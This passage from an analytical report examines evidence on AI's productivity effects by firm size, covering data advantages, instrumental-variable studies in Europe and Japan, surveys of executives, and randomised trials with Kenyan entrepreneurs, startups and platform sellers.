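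The kind of training data mattered more than training itself. The model that scored 83 on finding names had been trained on financial agreements similar to those in the test. The same method trained on general text scored 17, worse than either OpenAI model when given no examples. A small firm with a modest set of documents similar to its task could therefore do better than a large firm with millions of unrelated ones. Researchers trained the winning models on published collections, so the results did not depend on secret data.

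Including a few examples in the request can also improve results substantially. With 20 examples of the task, GPT-4's score on finding names rose from 36 to 57, and ChatGPT's from 29 to 52. An employee of a small firm could write 20 examples in an afternoon, but a model that scores 83 may need a labelled collection that only a firm with a steady flow of such documents would have. On most other tasks, a handful of examples added between one and four points. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step, which needs no extra data, raised its accuracy on one set of questions about company accounts from 69% to 78%.

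Retrieval depends less than fine-tuning on how much data a firm has. To answer a customer who asks whether a part fits a machine, the system needs the catalogue page that covers the part. A dealer with 300 products can have as complete a catalogue as one with 300,000, and the smaller catalogue is easier to search. If the larger dealer's staff cannot find things themselves, it gains more from retrieval because it has more to search, though its answers are not necessarily better.

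Retrieval is also easier to keep up to date. The newest financial document in BloombergGPT's training data dated from July 2022, so the model was eight months behind when Bloomberg published its results. *FinGPT* notes that markets change so fast that such a model needs costly retraining. A firm that uses retrieval only has to add new documents to its files.

Retrieval only partly weakens the premise that suppliers cannot get equivalent data. A supplier can sell a search tool to every firm in an industry without needing their data to make it work, but the facts in each firm's files, such as a customer's repair history or the terms of an old contract, stay proprietary. A large firm has more of these facts, but it also has more customers to use them on, so it may have no better data on each customer than a small firm does.

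### Can large firms use the data they hold?

Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, suggest that a whole technical field's readiness for AI matters a great deal. They followed Chinese listed firms from 2016 to 2022. As a proxy for each field's readiness, they measured how often its patents also carried AI-related classification codes, then gave each firm the average score of the fields in which it held patents. They measured a firm's AI capability by combining its public statements, hiring and AI assets.

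Firms with more AI capability gained more in productivity and innovation where their fields were ready, but little where they were unprepared or already obsolete. The effect came mainly from advances outside the firm, especially academic research, rather than from firms moving into readier fields. In drug discovery, for example, the researchers attribute early failures to scattered or inaccessible biomedical data, and later successes partly to large shared databases. A drug company's private archive may have been worth little until others had built the databases and methods needed to use it.

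This evidence is indirect because patents show how far a field has combined its technology with AI, but not how much data a particular firm holds or how good that data is. The period studied also ended just as generative AI became widely available, and general models may since have made some unprepared fields easier to enter.

Very large American companies have also found it hard to turn their data into deep use of AI. Yu and colleagues estimate that 11% of S&P 500 firms had deeply integrated AI into their business in 2025, and another 10% used it in production with explicit financial goals. The annual reports of about 18% showed no sign of current use. Technology firms made up about two-thirds of the deep adopters, although banks, insurers and retailers also hold huge amounts of customer data.

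The link between adoption and number of employees mentioned earlier appeared only among technology firms. If larger archives generally led larger firms to adopt AI, the link should appear in other industries too. It might be hard to detect in this sample, however, because the median company had 20,000 employees. Under the −0.3 rule, a firm with 40,000 employees and twice as much data as a firm with 20,000 would have only 19% less reducible error, while the gap between firms with 20 and 20,000 employees could be far larger.

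## Do large adopters gain more productivity than small ones?

Large adopters probably gain more, but nobody has measured the difference precisely. In the largest study to compare firm sizes, AI raised labour productivity mainly at medium-sized and large European firms. Executives at large American firms also expect bigger gains in 2026 than executives at small firms do, mostly because the large firms plan to employ fewer people. The other studies have too few large firms or too few small adopters to settle the question.

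### Gains at European firms

Aldasoro and colleagues used the European Investment Bank's annual survey of about 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and 800 in the US. They linked the answers to company accounts and counted a firm as an adopter if it used big data analytics and AI. Adoption raised labour productivity by 4% on average, while employment did not change and wages rose. Medium-sized and large firms gained significantly more than small ones (10 to 49 employees).

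The difficulty in any such study is that productive firms may be more likely to buy AI in the first place. A simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters would then credit AI with an advantage that the adopters already had. Aldasoro and colleagues tried to avoid this with an instrumental variable (or instrument), which is something that changes a firm's chance of adopting AI but affects its productivity in no other way. Their instrument is AI adoption among similar American firms, and they used it in four steps:

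1. For each EU firm, find American firms of the same sector and size with similar investment, innovation, financing and management practices.
2. Calculate what share of those American firms use AI.
3. Use that share to predict whether the EU firm uses AI.
4. Estimate how productivity varies with predicted adoption instead of actual adoption.

American firms operate under different laws and policies, so their adoption should reflect how well AI suits a given kind of business rather than conditions in Europe. Aldasoro and colleagues took the idea from a 1998 study by Rajan and Zingales, who used American data similarly to study how industries depend on outside finance.

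In its simplest form, the method divides one difference by another:

effect of AI = difference in productivity / difference in adoption.

Suppose 50% of the American counterparts of one group of European firms use AI, and 30% of the counterparts of a second group do. Among the European firms themselves, 45% of the first group and 25% of the second use AI, and the first group is 0.8% more productive. If AI is the only reason for that gap, the 20-point difference in adoption produced it, so adopting AI raises a firm's productivity by 0.8% / 0.20 = 4%.

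### Could American adoption be linked to productivity in another way?

The method gives a wrong estimate if the firms with a high predicted adoption rate are more productive for some other reason, and better management is a plausible one. An EU firm gets a high predicted rate because it resembles innovative, well-managed American firms, and good management raises productivity without AI. Dividing the gap by 0.20 multiplies any such error by five, so if better management alone made the first group in the example another 0.4% more productive, the gap would be 1.2% and the estimated effect would be 6%.

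Aldasoro and colleagues reduce this problem by controlling for country, sector, year and several financial variables. Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* reports that they also checked that the matched American and European firms were almost identical in observable characteristics. That check shows that the matching worked, but it can't show that the shared characteristics affect productivity only through AI. Other technologies, such as cloud software, may also have spread to the same kinds of firm on both continents at the same time.

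Another reason for caution is that Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker. In the growth formula from the first section, with capital's share at 0.30, a 4% gain from capital alone requires about 14% more capital per worker. A firm with, say, $100,000 of capital per worker would have to add $14,000, about 40 times what the median small American firm expects to spend on AI per employee in 2026. So the adopters were probably investing in much besides AI. Some of that investment may have been needed for AI to work, but some may have happened anyway.

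The evidence on differences between size classes is weaker than the evidence on the average effect. Firms are matched partly on size, so within a size class the instrument varies only with the other matching characteristics, such as management and innovation, which are the most likely to affect productivity directly. The American sample is also small. If 800 firms fell evenly into four sectors and three size classes, each group would have about 67 firms. With a true adoption rate of 30%, chance alone could put a group's measured rate between about 19% and 41%. Pooling several years would narrow that range, but also matching on management and finance would widen it.

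The 4% also mixes different kinds of AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which compares the designs of firm-level AI studies, reports that the European study covers 2019 to 2024 and does not separate bought from internally developed AI, or generative from predictive AI. Most of those years came before generative AI was common in business. If large firms built more of their own systems, part of their larger gain may come from building AI, where scale matters much more than in renting it.

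### Training, software and data

Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI raised productivity more at firms that also invested in software and data or in training. According to Slashdot's summary, an extra percentage point of spending on workforce training amplified AI's effect on productivity by 5.9%, and an extra point on software and data by 2.4%. The 5.9% could be a proportion of the effect, in which case an extra point of training spending would turn a 4% gain into 4.24%, a difference a firm would hardly notice. It could also mean 5.9 percentage points, which would turn the 4% gain into 9.9%. Aldasoro and colleagues call these investments critical, which fits the second reading better.

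heise online's *Economically significant* reports from the same study that small firms often lack the resources and expertise to use AI on the scale required. The researchers recommend that the EU help them financially. But a small firm can spend the same percentage on training as a large one. A ten-person firm that did this would benefit about as much if the percentage is what matters, but much less if a good course has a high fixed price.

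Large adopters gain more than small ones, but fixed costs alone would produce the opposite, because small firms facing the same cost should adopt only where they expect an unusually large gain. Either small firms are poor at predicting where AI will raise productivity, or large firms have some other advantage that outweighs this selection effect.

### What executives report and expect

Baslandze and colleagues asked American finance executives how AI had changed, or would change, their own firms. This method needs no instrument, but the answers are opinions, and those for 2026 are forecasts made around the end of 2025. The table gives the average answers for large firms (at least 500 employees) and small firms (all others). The third row is the change in revenue minus the change in employment.

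| Change attributed to AI | Small, 2025 | Large, 2025 | Small, expected 2026 | Large, expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +0.54% | +1.04% | +1.82% | +1.83% |
| Employment | −0.01% | −0.01% | +0.08% | −0.70% |
| Revenue per employee (implied) | +0.55% | +1.05% | +1.74% | +2.53% |
| Output per worker (asked directly) | +1.67% | +2.10% | +2.97% | +3.06% |

Baslandze and colleagues put the implied gain for 2026 at 1.62% for small firms and 2.41% for large ones, slightly below the figures in the third row. These are probably averages, though the paper calls them medians, because weighting them by the numbers of small and large firms in the sample gives 1.8%, which matches the average for all firms.

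For 2026, large firms expect AI to raise their revenue by no larger a percentage than small firms do. They expect larger productivity gains almost entirely because they expect to employ fewer people, while small firms expect to hire slightly. In 2025, by contrast, large firms reported about twice the revenue gain of small ones, and neither group reported any meaningful change in employment.

These averages also include the 17% of small firms and 6% of large ones that expected to spend nothing on AI in 2026. If those firms expected no gain, the average expected gain among firms planning to spend would be about 2.1% for small firms and 2.7% for large ones, and the gap would shrink from 0.8 percentage points to about 0.6. The estimates are also coarse because executives chose from bands. An answer of "1 to 5%" counts as 3%, whether the firm expected 1% or 5%.

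Larger AI budgets do not seem to explain the gap. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI had larger productivity gains than firms that did not, but among investors, spending more made only a modest difference. The firm's reason for investing mattered more. Expected productivity growth for 2026 was 1.2 percentage points higher at firms that considered developing or improving products a very important reason, and 1.1 points higher at those that said the same of reaching and serving customers. The difference for cutting labour costs was 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance, though this motive mattered somewhat more at large firms.

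Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia at about the same time, and 89% said that AI had had no effect on their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. Even if all of the other 11% had gained 5%, the average gain across all firms would have been 0.55%. That is close to the 0.6% for 2025 that the American survey implies, but far below the 4% that Aldasoro and colleagues estimate for European adopters. Non-adopters cannot account for the whole gap, because 69% of the firms in the four countries use AI. Executives may not notice gains that build up slowly, or the European estimate may include the effects of good management and other investment.

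The executives expected larger productivity gains over the next three years, averaging 1.4%. Those at larger and higher-paying firms expected bigger gains, and those at large firms also expected bigger job cuts. Across all firms, the executives forecast 0.8% more output and 0.7% fewer employees, so about half of the expected productivity gain comes from employing fewer people. American executives forecast a gain of 2.25% over three years, or about 0.75% a year. The finance executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected more than twice that in 2026 alone, so such forecasts depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how.

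### The Japanese estimates

Kikuchi (2025), in *AI Investment and Firm Productivity*, found that productivity gains from AI rose steadily with firm size. The study covers 547 Japanese firms from 2018 to 2023, 164 of which had adopted AI. It estimates the effect on total factor productivity, using each chief executive's age, technical education and technology experience as instruments. Younger and more technically trained chief executives were more likely to invest in AI.

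The third column of the table gives the range that would usually contain the true effect if the method were sound. It extends about two standard errors (a measure of chance variation) on either side of the estimate.

| Employees | Estimated effect | Likely range | Share using AI | Instrument strength (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.8% | 0.2% to 1.4% | 12.4% | 8.2 |
| 11–50 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 2.7% | 18.7% | 6.1 |
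| 51–250 | 2.3% | 1.3% to 3.3% | 32.1% | 21.2 |
| Over 250 | 4.2% | 2.6% to 5.8% | 41.3% | 27.5 |

Neighbouring ranges overlap, but the 3.4-point gap between the largest and smallest firms is far too wide to be chance if the standard errors are right. The last column, which measures how well the instruments predict AI investment, gives reason to doubt the estimates for small firms. Researchers often treat a value below 10 as a warning. A weak instrument makes the denominator in the division described above small and uncertain, so the estimate can be badly wrong and its usual range too narrow.

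The estimate for the smallest firms also looks too precise. That class has 588 yearly records, of which 12.4%, or about 73, come from firms using AI. If productivity at such firms moved by a hypothetical 10% a year for reasons unrelated to AI, an average over 73 records would typically be off by about 1.2 points, but the study's standard error is 0.3.

The instruments have another problem, which affects all four classes. Kikuchi compares each firm with itself over time and allows for changes common to all firms in a year. Chief executives who stay in the job all age at the same rate and keep the same education, so the instruments can change independently only when a firm replaces its chief executive. A new one may reorganise the business, close weak divisions or hire better managers as well as buying AI, and the estimate attributes the effects of all these changes to AI.

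The meaning of the percentages is also unclear, because Kikuchi defines the AI variable as the logarithm of AI spending but describes the result as the gain from adopting AI. If the definition is right, 4.2% is the gain from multiplying AI spending by about 2.7, not the gain from adoption. The paper's reference list contains errors too, including the wrong co-authors for a well-known study of AI and firm growth. The Japanese results show a difference in the same direction as the European ones, but they add little evidence about its size.

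### Medical device makers

Among makers of medical devices, the gain from AI is well established for small firms and uncertain for large ones. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026) uses clearance records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear AI-enabled devices before they can be sold in the US, to identify exactly when a firm brought an AI product to market. The records do not show whether the firm uses AI in its own work, so the study measures the return to selling AI rather than using it.

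Shermatov and colleagues first estimated how much each firm collaborated with outside organisations on AI research. They then used this estimate and other characteristics, including the firm's AI patents, to predict its probability of launching an AI device. Finally, they estimated how labour productivity (value added per employee) varied with that probability. The table gives the results for two ways of predicting the launch, with standard errors in brackets. Each estimate is roughly the percentage rise in productivity associated with a one-point rise in the probability of a launch.

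| | Up to 500 employees | Over 500 employees | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction | 0.85 (0.40) | 2.02 (1.16) | 1.62 (0.54) |
| Probit prediction | 0.98 (0.29) | 0.54 (0.47) | 1.87 (0.33) |
| Firms (linear prediction) | 355 | 109 | 433 |

The sample has only 109 large firms, too few to tell whether large or small firms gained more. In both rows, only the estimate for small firms is statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups is not. In the first row, the estimate for large firms is more than twice that for small firms, and it is not significant only because it is so imprecise. The gap of 1.18 is smaller than its standard error of about 1.22, so chance could easily have produced it. In the second row, the estimate for small firms is higher, again by less than the margin of error.

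The estimates are also too large to take literally. The first figure for small firms implies that going from no chance of a launch to a certain launch multiplies productivity by 2.3, and the figure for all firms implies a factor of five. One cleared device is unlikely to raise productivity that much. Many firms appear in the data only once, so Shermatov and colleagues could not compare each firm with its own past. Firms with many AI patents were probably more productive to begin with, in which case the estimates include some of that advantage.

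Shermatov and colleagues also found that one additional outside partner raised the probability of launching an AI device by 4.7 percentage points for small firms and 2.8 for large ones. They think outside partners make up for the research staff that small firms lack. Profit margins showed no significant gain at small firms. Large firms showed a weak gain under one of the two methods, perhaps because established companies can keep more of the return from a new product.

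### Small and short-lived gains in Ireland

Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, followed Irish firms from 2013 to 2024 and found that the average productivity gain from AI was small, came late and did not last. They used propensity score matching rather than an instrument, pairing adopters with non-adopters whose characteristics gave them a similar estimated probability of adopting AI. For each year after adoption, they estimated the effect as the difference between the two groups' changes in productivity since before the adopters started.

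This comparison removes permanent differences between firms, such as one firm always being 10% more productive than its counterpart. Aldasoro and colleagues controlled for country, sector and year but compared different firms with one another, which may be one reason they found a larger effect. Neither method fully accounts for firms that adopt AI because their business is already picking up.

The Irish results do not separate small firms from large ones, but the timing they describe matters for any study that does. Suppose every adopter, whatever its size, gains nothing in the first year, 3% in the second and 1% in the third. Large firms have generally adopted AI earlier, so a survey might include most large adopters in their second year and most small ones in their first. It would then show larger gains at large firms, even though size makes no difference. A survey taken a year later could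 show larger gains at small firms.

Siedschlag and Duran found larger, faster and more lasting effects than average when firms used AI for marketing, business administration and computer security, and when they used technologies that automate workflows or help with decisions. Colajanni, using data from across Europe, also found that the link between AI and labour productivity was most visible in marketing and sales, and strongest for process automation and image recognition. Firms of every size do marketing and administration, so small firms are not obviously excluded from the uses with larger effects.

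Among S&P 500 firms, which are at the top of the size range, AI adoption had no significant link with revenue per employee. Yu and colleagues suggest that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive employees may find AI more attractive, which would hide a real gain. The advantage of size may also level off well below the size of these firms.

### Why size classes cannot locate a threshold

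Even a reliable estimate for each size class would not show how large a firm must be to gain more from AI, because each estimate averages over all the firms in its class. The class "50 to 249 employees", for example, includes firms with 50 employees and firms with almost five times as many. The table shows the productivity gains of six hypothetical adopters under three patterns.

| Employees | Threshold at 100 | Thresholds at 50 and 250 | Gradual rise |
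|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| 200 | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| 300 | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 6% | 6% | 7% |

In all three patterns, the average gain is 0% for firms with 10 to 49 employees, 3% for those with 50 to 249 and 6% for those with 250 or more. A researcher who saw only these averages could not tell a sudden jump from a steady climb. The difference matters to a firm with 60 employees that is considering growing to 120. Its return would rise from 0% to 6% under the first pattern but would not change under the second.

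Statistical offices chose these boundaries for general reporting, long before AI was common in business, so there is no reason to expect a threshold to fall on one of them. The boundary for large firms is 250 employees in the European and Japanese studies but 500 in the American survey and the medical device study, so the four sets of estimates would not be directly comparable even if each were perfectly accurate.

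### How to estimate a threshold

To find a threshold, researchers need each firm's exact number of employees and a regression that estimates the break point instead of assuming it. In the simplest version, an adopter's productivity gain is g₁ if it has no more than τ employees and g₂ if it has more, and all three numbers are unknown. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate value for τ, such as 40 employees, and estimate g₁ and g₂ with the usual controls.
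2. Record how far the model's predictions are from the actual data.
3. Repeat for every other plausible value, and keep the τ with the smallest total error.
4. Treat every τ that fits almost as well as the best one as still possible, which gives a range for the threshold.

Researchers must then check whether a threshold exists, because this search always produces a best value, even in data with no break. They can do this by simulating many data sets in which AI helps firms of all sizes equally, running the same search on each, and seeing how often an equally good fit turns up by chance. They should also compare the jump with a gradual rise, since a model that allows only a jump will estimate one even if the rise is gradual. If a smooth curve fits just as well, returns improve with firm size, but firms don't need to reach a particular size.

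Such a study needs many more adopters than the 164 in the Japanese study. If productivity growth varies between firms with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and adopters above the threshold gain 3 points more than those below it, researchers would need about 1,600 adopters on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need many more to tell whether the threshold is at 80 employees or 150. Using an instrument would raise the number further, because it uses only part of the variation in adoption.

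The European Investment Bank's survey comes much closer. If 30% of its 12,000 European firms used AI, it would have about 3,600 adopters a year, and the linked company accounts could supply exact employee numbers. However, the instrument would need changing. Aldasoro and colleagues match European firms with American firms of similar size, and if they do this by size class, a firm's predicted adoption jumps when it crosses a class boundary. Researchers might then find a threshold at that boundary only because the matching created a jump there.

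Researchers should measure a firm's size before it adopts AI, because AI can change the number of employees. The large firms in the American survey expect to cut staff, and a firm that went from 510 employees to 495 would move into the small group, where its productivity gain would then be counted. Researchers also need to know how much AI each firm uses and what it costs. Without the cost, they can estimate the size at which AI raises output per worker, but not the size at which it raises profit.

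A single threshold for the whole economy may not exist. In the cost models for computer vision, specialised firms broke even with far fewer employees than diversified ones. If the true threshold were 50 employees in one industry and 500 in another, a search across both might produce either number, or one in between that fits neither industry. Researchers would have to search each industry separately, with enough adopters in each.

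Official records could supply some of these numbers. Siedschlag and Duran used confidential firm-level data from Ireland's statistics office, and *From the firm- to the application-level* lists a 2025 French study that links the national technology survey to business registers. In that study, firms using predictive AI had more volatile productivity growth, mainly those that bought their AI instead of developing it. Small firms mostly buy their AI, so their gains may be especially hard to detect, and a threshold study would need more small adopters than the calculation above suggests. The technology surveys run by European statistical offices leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, so they cannot be used to find a threshold below that size.

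## What do small firms gain when they use AI?

Small firms that pay for AI regularly earn a few per cent more revenue than firms that only try it, but their profit margins hardly change. In randomised trials with small firms, results range from a loss of nearly 10% to almost double the revenue, depending on the business and on what its owner does with the AI. Nearly all of this research covers only small firms, so it can't show whether large firms would gain more.

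### Revenue after a year of paying for AI

In the JPMorganChase Institute's study, businesses that used AI regularly took in about $47,000 (4%) more in their first year than those that only tried it, and spent about $31,000 more.

The two estimates imply about $16,000 of extra profit, which is too little to change the margin much. A business with a 10% margin would go from $120,000 of profit on $1.2 million of revenue to $136,000 on $1,247,000, a margin of 10.9%. The $16,000 is also uncertain, because it is the difference between two estimates, each with its own error.

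Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Small businesses using AI made $47,000 more in a year, JPMorganChase finds* that regular AI users put a larger share of their card spending into software and digital marketing. The Institute interprets the results as a sign that these firms were scaling up rather than mainly cutting costs.

A chatbot subscription probably did not produce the whole gain. Most of the small businesses that paid for AI by Chase card in July 2026 spent at most $50 that month, or $600 over a year. An extra $47,000 would be about 78 times that, and the extra $16,000 of profit would be about 27 times. If subscriptions usually returned that much, few owners would cancel them. More likely, the firms used AI as part of an expansion that also included advertising and other software, or the regular users were already growing faster.

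The gain also depended on the firm's age. In months 13 to 18, firms up to three years old were 6.1% ahead of the comparison group, and those aged four to seven were 7.3% ahead. Firms aged eight or more showed no statistically significant gain at any point in the 18 months. Chi Mac, one of the report's authors, told Lichtenberg that older firms may have established processes that make AI harder to fit in, or may lack the staff to integrate it. Lichtenberg compares these firms to factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric one but kept the old layout and saw little improvement. Mac added that the data cannot test this explanation.

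### What the comparison with triers can show

Triers, the firms that paid for AI and then stopped, are a better comparison group for firms that kept paying than firms that never paid. Like the firms that kept paying, triers had heard of the technology, had a use in mind and were willing to spend money on it. The comparison still depends on why some firms kept paying and others stopped.

The four-point gap in growth between regular users and triers in the Chase data could arise even if AI had no effect on revenue. Suppose a thousand firms try AI, of which half are about to grow by 10% and half will not grow. Growing firms have more spare money and more work to do, so 70% of them keep paying for AI, compared with 30% of the others. The regular users are then 350 growing firms and 150 stagnant ones, with average growth of 7%. The firms that only tried it are 150 growing and 350 stagnant, with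 average growth of 3%.

Matching firms on their past growth would reduce this problem but not remove it, because an owner who has just signed a large contract knows about it before it appears in any bank record.

The same mechanism could explain the pattern by age. Growth rates usually vary more among young firms than among older ones. If the growing half of the older firms grew by only 2%, the gap in the example would shrink from 4 points to 0.8, which would be hard to detect. Legacy processes and selection predict the same result, so the age figures are not enough to distinguish them.

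Another bias works in the opposite direction because JPMorganChase identifies AI use from payments. A firm that moves from a paid chatbot to a free one appears to have stopped using AI. If free AI also helps firms that stopped paying, the gap between the groups understates the benefit. Even if AI caused all of the 4%, that would be the gain for firms that found AI worth keeping, so a firm that tried it and found no use for it should not expect the same from paying for another year.

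### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

A randomised experiment avoids the selection problem because chance decides who gets the AI. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports one with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The median owner was 26 years old, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Most made about $15 to $340 a month in profit from businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés.

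Half of the owners got free, unlimited use of an assistant built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and its only information about the business was what the owner typed. The other half got a business training guide, which served as a placebo because earlier research had shown that such guides almost never change anything. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business.

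The researchers surveyed the owners four times over the next two months and combined their revenue and profit into one index. The table gives the effect on that index in standard deviations, a measure of how much performance varies between businesses. The weaker and stronger halves are the owners who performed below and above the median before the trial.

| Owners | Effect of the assistant | Likely range | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
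|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |

The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for weaker businesses and a possible gain of over 15% for stronger ones. The loss is better established, because the range for the stronger half includes zero.

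The average effect was too small to distinguish from zero, but there may still have been one. If the whole sample converts to percentages at about the same rate as the two halves, the effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 5% to a gain of about 13%. An average gain of 4%, like the one in the Chase data, is well within that range.

Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each on average, but they differed in which suggestions they used. Among the weaker owners, 39% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners were more likely to describe something specific to their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. Otis and colleagues found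 this by analysing the owners' descriptions after the trial, so this finding is less secure than the difference in performance.

A generic price cut could do harm. If a shop sells an item for 100 shillings that costs it 80, a 10% discount halves the profit on each sale, from 20 shillings to 10. The shop then has to sell twice as many to earn what it did before.

The index measures revenue and profit, so the weaker half were mostly the smaller businesses. Even among firms this tiny, the larger ones seem to have fared better with AI. GPT-4 is more than three years old, and a current agent that can read a shop's accounts might warn against a discount the shop cannot afford.

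### Startups that learned where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a trial of 515 startups in a ten-week programme. Every startup got access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. Because both groups had AI, the difference in their results measures the value of knowing where to use it.

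The group that studied the cases did better on most measures:

- They found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy.
- They completed 12% more tasks.
- They were 18% more likely to win paying customers.
- They had 1.9 times the revenue of the other group.
- They sought 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for labour did not change.

These firms were at an early stage. Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that only about a third had any revenue when they joined, so doubling revenue would not take much for many of them.

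Revenue gains were also largest at and above the 90th percentile, so the most successful firms in the first group led their counterparts by much more than ordinary firms did. Average revenue can rise sharply even if most firms gain nothing. For example, if 90 startups earn $1,000 each and ten earn $20,000 each, raising only the top ten to $46,100 each would make total revenue 1.9 times as high. The actual gains were less concentrated, since Buteau reports some benefit at all levels, but a typical participant should not expect to double its sales.

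Otis and colleagues divided owners in Kenya by how they were doing before the trial, whereas Kim and colleagues compared the firms that ended up on top in each group. Some of those top firms may have started out weak, so they are not equivalent to the stronger half in Kenya.

Buteau relays one of the researchers' estimates that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. The group that studied the cases found 2.7 more uses than the other group, and 1.26 to the power 2.7 is about 1.9, so under this estimate the extra uses account for the entire revenue gain. But the cases may also have taught founders other things, such as when to launch or how to price a service, in which case each use of AI raised revenue by less than 26%. Founders reported some of the data themselves, and ten weeks is too short to show whether the lead lasts.

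### Small sellers on a large platform

Small firms can also benefit from AI that someone else runs for them. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses seven randomised experiments run on an international shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024. The platform built the AI tools itself, and most of its hundreds of thousands of sellers are small businesses.

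| Use of AI | Result |
|---|---|
| Chatbot answering questions before a purchase | Sales up 16.3% |
| Translating and interpreting search queries | Sales up 2–3% |
| Writing product descriptions | Sales up 2–3% |
| Writing marketing messages | Orders up 2.8% |
| Writing titles for Google advertisements | No detectable effect on sales |
| Helping sellers contest disputed card payments | Success rate up 15% |
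| Translating live chats | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

The largest gain is weak evidence about small firms because the platform, which counts as a large seller, tested the chatbot and the product descriptions only on goods it sold itself. In the remaining trials where the researchers could separate sellers, they defined small ones in three ways: by annual sales, by years on the platform (under five) and by staff accounts (under three). Smaller and newer sellers often seemed to gain more, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

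Gains were larger where the existing work was poor or missing. AI-written descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products whose original descriptions had fewer than 50 words, and had no significant effect on sales of products with longer descriptions. Small sellers with no time to write good descriptions would presumably be in the first group, but this trial did not include any such sellers.

The platform chose the tool, handled the training and decided where AI would help once for all sellers, so a seller with one employee got the same search tool as a seller with a hundred. However, these experiments measure sales, not what sellers earned after the platform's fees and their other costs.

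### Does AI make up for missing expertise?

Some people expect AI to help small firms most because it gives them skills they could not afford to hire. The owner of a six-person café does the legal work, accounting and marketing that a company with 5,000 employees hires specialists to do. Suppose a marketing campaign brings in $10,000 when the owner plans it alone and $16,000 with AI, while a specialist's campaign brings in $20,000 without AI and $21,000 with it. AI then raises campaign revenue by 60% for the café and 5% for the larger company.

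Experiments on narrow tasks support this. Otis and colleagues cite several trials in which AI helped less skilled workers most at jobs such as writing business documents and answering customers. Similarly, inexperienced shoppers on the platform responded more to the AI tools than experienced ones did.

The argument runs into trouble when the owner has to decide what to do, because someone without expertise is also badly placed to judge the advice. If a share p of the changes an owner makes are right for the business, each right one adds G and each wrong one costs L, the average gain per change is

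p × G − (1 − p) × L.

If G and L are both $100 a month, an owner who chooses well 60% of the time when using the adviser gains an average of $20 a month per change, while one who chooses well 45% of the time loses $10. This fits the Kenyan results, where the weaker owners did worse with the adviser. For the stronger half, the gain was about as large as that from the best business training programmes, at a fraction of the cost.

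In the startup trial, AI did not supply the missing expertise either. Both groups could have asked a leading model how to reorganise a company around AI, yet the group that studied real cases found many more uses. Dynamic Business' *Why most small businesses using AI still aren't seeing productivity gains* describes a similar obstacle, quoting the head of an Australian small-business association who says that owners are short of time and often don't know where to start. The association found that 14% of small and medium-sized firms had built AI into their business in a meaningful way, while a separate study found that 43% had adopted it to some degree. The association is asking the government to pay for more support, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

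In late 2024, the OECD surveyed over 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries for *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* and found that 31% used generative AI. Among users that had experienced a skill gap, 39% said AI had helped make up for it. A third of firms said AI had reduced the workload of the staff or the owner.

Firms also reported that AI made them less dependent on outside contractors, as one would expect if it now does some of the work of a freelance designer or translator. But they reported a greater need for highly skilled workers, which suggests that AI does not simply replace skill. AI may do the routine part of a specialist's job and leave a small firm needing someone who can check the result.

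These answers are owners' impressions, and "helped to compensate" could mean anything from saving a salary to tidying up an email. The survey is also two years old, and it includes no large firms for comparison, so it cannot show that AI helps small firms *most*. Inc. Arabia's *61 percent of SMEs use AI but 76 percent remain early-stage adopters* describes a newer OECD survey of 2,018 firms in 12 countries, conducted in late 2025 and early 2026. That survey recruited firms online, so they were more digitally experienced than most, but about three-quarters were still at an early stage of adoption.

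The evidence fits the argument best for work whose result an owner can judge quickly, such as translating a message or writing a missing product description, and worst for pricing, expansion and other decisions where a mistake shows up only in the next month's revenue.

### Tiny firms with very large revenue

News stories about companies with one or two people and millions in revenue make a more dramatic case for small firms. In a more modest example from the startup trial, a team with no technical staff built an AI system that sorted bids, checked them against the rules and set prices, and went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The example shows that such growth is possible, but not how often it happens or what the same founders would have earned without the system.

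Failed AI businesses rarely make the news. If 100,000 people started businesses run largely by AI and one in 10,000 reached $1 million in revenue, readers would hear about those ten but not the other 99,990.

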